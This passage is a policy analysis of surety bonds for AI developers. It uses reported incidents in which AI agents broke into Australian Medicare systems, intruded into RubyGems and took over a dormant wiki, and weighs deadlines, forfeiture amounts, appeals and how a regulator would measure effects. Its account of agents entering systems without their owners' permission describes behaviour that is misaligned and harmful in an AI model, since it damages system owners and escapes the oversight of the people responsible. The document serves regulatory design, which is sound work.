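Under the example's rules, OpenAI's report was 26 days late, which would cost it $52 million. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts." A developer needs time to investigate, so the three-day deadline should apply only to a short first notice, with the details to follow. OpenAI used an inbox that staff checked only once a day, so the regulator would also need a contact that someone monitors at all hours.

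OpenAI would probably have forfeited nothing for breaking its published plan. It published its framework for reporting such incidents on September 16, six days after the email. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, but sets no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify an outsider. A 29-day delay would therefore have been consistent with the framework even if OpenAI had adopted it earlier.

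A bond forfeited only for breaking the law might have paid nothing either. The agent reportedly broke no existing Australian law, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The bond's own terms therefore have to define each breach.

To set the forfeiture for the harm itself, the panel would have to decide whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions with an agent that could reach the open internet. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor, so suppose the panel set this forfeiture at $20 million. With the $52 million for lateness, OpenAI would lose $72 million, or about half a day's revenue.

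### Whether forfeiture would punish honesty

Before September, only OpenAI knew about the break-in. The government's own systems had missed it for 12 weeks. If OpenAI had said nothing, the incident might never have become known.

Suppose a developer discovers a similar incident and would forfeit $20 million for the harm if it reported the incident promptly. If it hid the incident, it would lose $500 million if outsiders uncovered it. With a one in 50 chance of that happening, the expected loss from hiding it is $10 million. A developer that cared only about money would hide it. OpenAI did report the Medicare incident, although late, when it had no bond to lose. A badly designed bond could make such reports less likely.

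One remedy is to cut the forfeiture for harm by 90% when the developer reports on time. Reporting then costs $2 million, which is cheaper than not reporting even if the chance of discovery is only one in 50. The Australian review recommended exploring a similar idea, legal protection for developers that report incidents and near misses. But the discount weakens the incentive to prevent harm, so prevention would depend more on the required tests and on lawsuits.

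Outsiders sometimes find incidents first. OpenAI acknowledged some only after others had reported them publicly, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The article also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported.

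Under the example's rules, that disagreement could determine whether the company loses $500 million or nothing. The bond should therefore define an incident by what the model did, such as entering or changing a system without the system owner's permission.

The reporting deadline also gives developers a reason not to search their records, because a developer that never searches has nothing to report. OpenAI found the Medicare incident by searching its records. The regulator could make this search one of the required tests, so that skipping it would cost a developer $100 million. If OpenAI had reviewed its agents' runs every month, it could have found the June break-in by late July.

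Anthropic's mistake fits the rule on harm better than the rule on late reports. Checking that a test environment is closed off from the internet is a reasonable precaution, and a panel could decide fairly quickly whether anyone had checked. Lateness is harder to judge because the deadline depends on when each company found out. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

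### The same bond for three developers

At the rates Texas oil operators paid, a $500 million bond would cost a financially strong developer $5 million to $12.5 million a year (1% to 2.5%) and a weak one $50 million to $75 million (10% to 15%). These figures are only illustrative, because surety companies have no history of claims on AI developers on which to base prices.

| Developer | Likely yearly premium | Does it leave? | Does its conduct change? |
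|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory with $240 billion in cash | $5 million to $12.5 million | No | Faster reports, little else |
| Start-up with $300 million in cash | $50 million to $75 million | Probably | Yes, if it can get the bond |
| Foreign developer of open-weight models, financially weak | $50 million to $75 million | It closes its local service, but its models remain available | No |

The large laboratory would pay less than two hours' revenue a year for the bond. Sending a first notice of an incident costs it almost nothing, so a forfeiture of $2 million a day is enough to make it do so. But if finishing a safety test would delay a release and cost the laboratory $300 million in profit, it would rather skip the test and forfeit $100 million. To deter that, the forfeiture would have to exceed $300 million, or the regulator would need the power to block the release.

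The regulator can collect the bond from this laboratory faster than a fine of the same size, which is the main difference between the two. The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that fines can work for such companies, which he says are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough."

The start-up can't deposit $500 million in cash. If it spends $100 million a year on everything else, its cash would last three years without the bond, but two years or less if it paid the premium. A surety company would lose at least $200 million if the start-up forfeited the whole bond, so it would probably demand collateral, tying up money the start-up needs for computing. The start-up would probably train a smaller model that stays below the threshold, or sell itself to a larger company. This is sorting by capital, because a careful start-up would pay much the same premium as a careless one unless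 the surety company could tell them apart.

If the start-up did get the bond, it would have strong reasons to behave. A $100 million forfeiture would take a third of its cash, compared with 0.04% of the laboratory's. But the regulator could deter it about as well with a $30 million bond and forfeitures scaled down to match. The premium would be $3 million to $4.5 million, and a missed test would cost $6 million, which would deter the start-up if skipping the test gained it less than that.

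**The foreign developer** releases its weights for anyone to download. Suppose it also makes $20 million a year selling a hosted version of its models to customers in the country. A premium of at least $50 million would cost more than that business earns, so it would close the service. Anyone could still download and run the models, but the regulator would no longer receive the developer's incident reports. The government could forbid local cloud companies to host models from developers without a bond, but that wouldn't stop a criminal from running a private copy.

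A financially strong foreign developer with the same business would pay $5 million to $12.5 million and stay. As with visa bonds, the deposit could change its conduct more than a fine would, because the rest of its money is abroad.

### Bonds that governments fail to collect

This assumes that the regulator would collect the money. Since 2009, Medicare, the US federal health insurance program mainly for older people, has required most suppliers of wheelchairs, braces and similar equipment to have a $50,000 surety bond for each location. By July 2012 it had collected $263,000 from these bonds, according to the US health department's Office of Inspector General (*Surety Bonds Remain an Underutilized Tool to Protect Medicare from Supplier Overpayments*, 2013).

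The inspector general calculated that bonded suppliers owed Medicare about $50 million, though the agency that runs the program put it at $32 million. The bonds could not cover about $42 million of the $50 million, because some suppliers owed far more than $50,000. The agency had collected roughly 3% of the $8 million that the bonds could cover. At that rate, a developer facing forfeiture of a $500 million bond would expect to lose about $16 million.

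Most of the failure was administrative. The agency finished its instructions for collecting on the bonds more than two years after the requirement took effect, and blamed staff changes. It also lost the bond records of 27,763 suppliers while moving to a new database, and did not notice for a year. Its contractors had to wait 101 days after their first letter to a supplier before claiming on the bond, and the surety company then had another 30 days to pay. Collections had begun only months before July 2012, so the collection rate may have improved later.

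The requirement did remove some suppliers. Of the 312 that owed Medicare money and had no bond, 289 lost their right to bill the program within three months of the deadline. The 312 owed about $65,000 on average, compared with $45,000 for bonded suppliers in debt. This looks like sorting by risk, but the figures leave out suppliers with no debts, so they can't show how many honest businesses also left.

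The bond has not stopped fraud since then. It is still $50,000 and typically costs a supplier about $1,500. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Nation's Challenge to Combat Durable Medical Equipment Fraud in Medicare* (2026) concludes that it is not effectively protecting the program. Criminals buy suppliers that are already enrolled and list false owners to hide their involvement. Prosecutors accuse one group of billing Medicare for more than $10 billion this way. An AI regulator should therefore require a new bond whenever a developer changes owners.

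Medicare also has a 1998 rule requiring surety bonds from home health agencies, but it has never enforced it. According to the trade group AAPC, the inspector general estimated that Medicare would have recovered at least $39 million from these agencies between 2007 and 2011 with $50,000 bonds.

Courts have similar trouble collecting forfeited bail. Sawyer (2022), in *All profit, no risk*, found reports of serious collection problems in at least 28 states. Bail bond dealers owed Dallas County, Texas, more than $35 million, though some of the debts were decades old. Sawyer works for the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns to end money bail, but many of her examples come from government audits.

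Small procedural rules can make a bail bond worthless. When a defendant in Utah misses court, the clerk has 30 days to send a series of notices to both the bond dealer and the insurer, and any mistake releases them from paying. In North Carolina, a dealer can ask the court to cancel a forfeiture, and the request succeeds automatically unless someone objects within 20 days. Pinellas County, Florida, let three surety companies write more than 7,000 new bonds while they still owed money on old ones.

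Unpaid forfeitures also weaken the case that dealers' clients in Dallas came to court because the dealers had money at risk. A dealer who rarely pays has less reason to pursue clients who miss court, so more of the difference in appearance rates may come from which clients dealers accept.

### Who decides, and how a developer appeals

The example's rules are meant to avoid these failures. Once the panel finds a breach, the surety company or bank must pay within ten days, and the money goes into escrow while the developer appeals to a court. If the developer wins, it gets the money back with interest. The regulator can correct a clerical mistake without losing the case. A surety company that does not pay cannot write new bonds.

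Collecting the bond before the appeal is heard works for a large laboratory, which can wait for the ruling. But it could ruin a start-up, because the surety company would immediately ask it to repay a $100 million forfeiture that a court might later reverse. The surety company should therefore have to wait until the appeal is over before seeking repayment.

The people who accuse a developer should not also decide the case, and forfeited money should go to the general budget so that the regulator gains nothing from finding a breach. Australia plans a partial separation. Its new AI regulator would enforce penalties, while the AI Safety Institute would assess the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do this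 work. The example's panel would face the same shortage, since many people who understand these models work for the developers.

### When the developer gets the bond back

If a developer keeps its model on its own computers, nobody can use the model after the developer shuts it down. The regulator holds the bond for two years after the shutdown because incidents can take months to come to light.

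A developer that has released its model's weights can't withdraw the model from use, because copies will remain. If the regulator kept the bond until the danger was over, the developer might never get it back. A financially weak developer would then owe $50 million to $75 million a year indefinitely, and only the richest companies could release open models.

After a release, the developer controls very little. It can still report misuse and publish warnings, but it made its most important decisions earlier, when it tested the model and chose to publish the weights. The bond should therefore cover only those decisions and the developer's later reports, not everything strangers do with the model. In the example, the bond is held for five years, as in the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

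Surety companies usually sell bonds a year at a time, and one might cancel a developer's bond as soon as a released model looked dangerous. The developer should therefore buy all five years of cover before it publishes the weights. That would cost a strong developer $25 million to $62.5 million and a weak one $250 million to $375 million. The start-up with $300 million could not realistically pay that, so the rule would keep it from releasing weights even if it had tested the model carefully.

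### What a regulator should measure from the start

An AI regulator could stagger the start of its bonds, as Texas did, and assign each developer's start date at random. It should first introduce the tests and reporting deadlines for every developer, then stagger only the bond. Otherwise it could not separate the effect of the bond from the effect of the new rules, which is the problem with the evidence from North Dakota.

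Suppose there are 20 covered developers, each with one reportable incident a month, and ten of them post the bond six months before the others. Each group then has 60 incidents over those six months. If 30 reports are late in the group without a bond and 18 in the group with one, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 40. If the numbers were 30 and 24, chance would produce such a gap about one time in four, so the result would be weak evidence that the bond reduced late reporting. The uncertainty is larger than these odds suggest, because one badly run developer could account for many of the late reports.

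Counting reports can also mislead. If developers reported 20 of 100 incidents before the bond and 40 of 50 afterwards, reports would double although incidents had halved. The regulator needs a measure that does not depend on what developers choose to report. It could inspect a random sample of each developer's records every quarter. It could also set up decoy websites with known weaknesses and check whether developers report their agents' break-ins.

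For each incident, the regulator should record when it happened, when the developer found and reported it, and when an official read the report. In the Medicare case, finding the incident took 54 days and reporting it took 29. A bond with a reporting deadline might shorten only the second period, and the regulator could not see that from a single total.

These records should begin before the government announces the bond, because developers may change their behavior early, as Texas operators seem to have done. Australia plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027. If that law requires incident reports, those reports could provide the baseline for a later bond.

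To detect sorting, the regulator should keep records on developers that never post the bond, including those that abandon an application or train models just below the threshold. For each developer, it should record test results, cash, and the premium and collateral that surety companies demanded. With these records it could tell sorting by capital from sorting by risk. It should also find out who hired the staff or bought the models of the developers that left.

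The regulator also needs to publish how many breaches it found, how much money it ordered developers to forfeit, how much it collected and how long collection took. Only an outside investigation revealed that US Medicare had lost thousands of bond records.

The regulator should decide in advance which results would lead it to change the bond. For example, it could commit to replacing the flat $500 million with a scaled amount if, after two years, reports were no faster and developers with good test results had left because of the cost.
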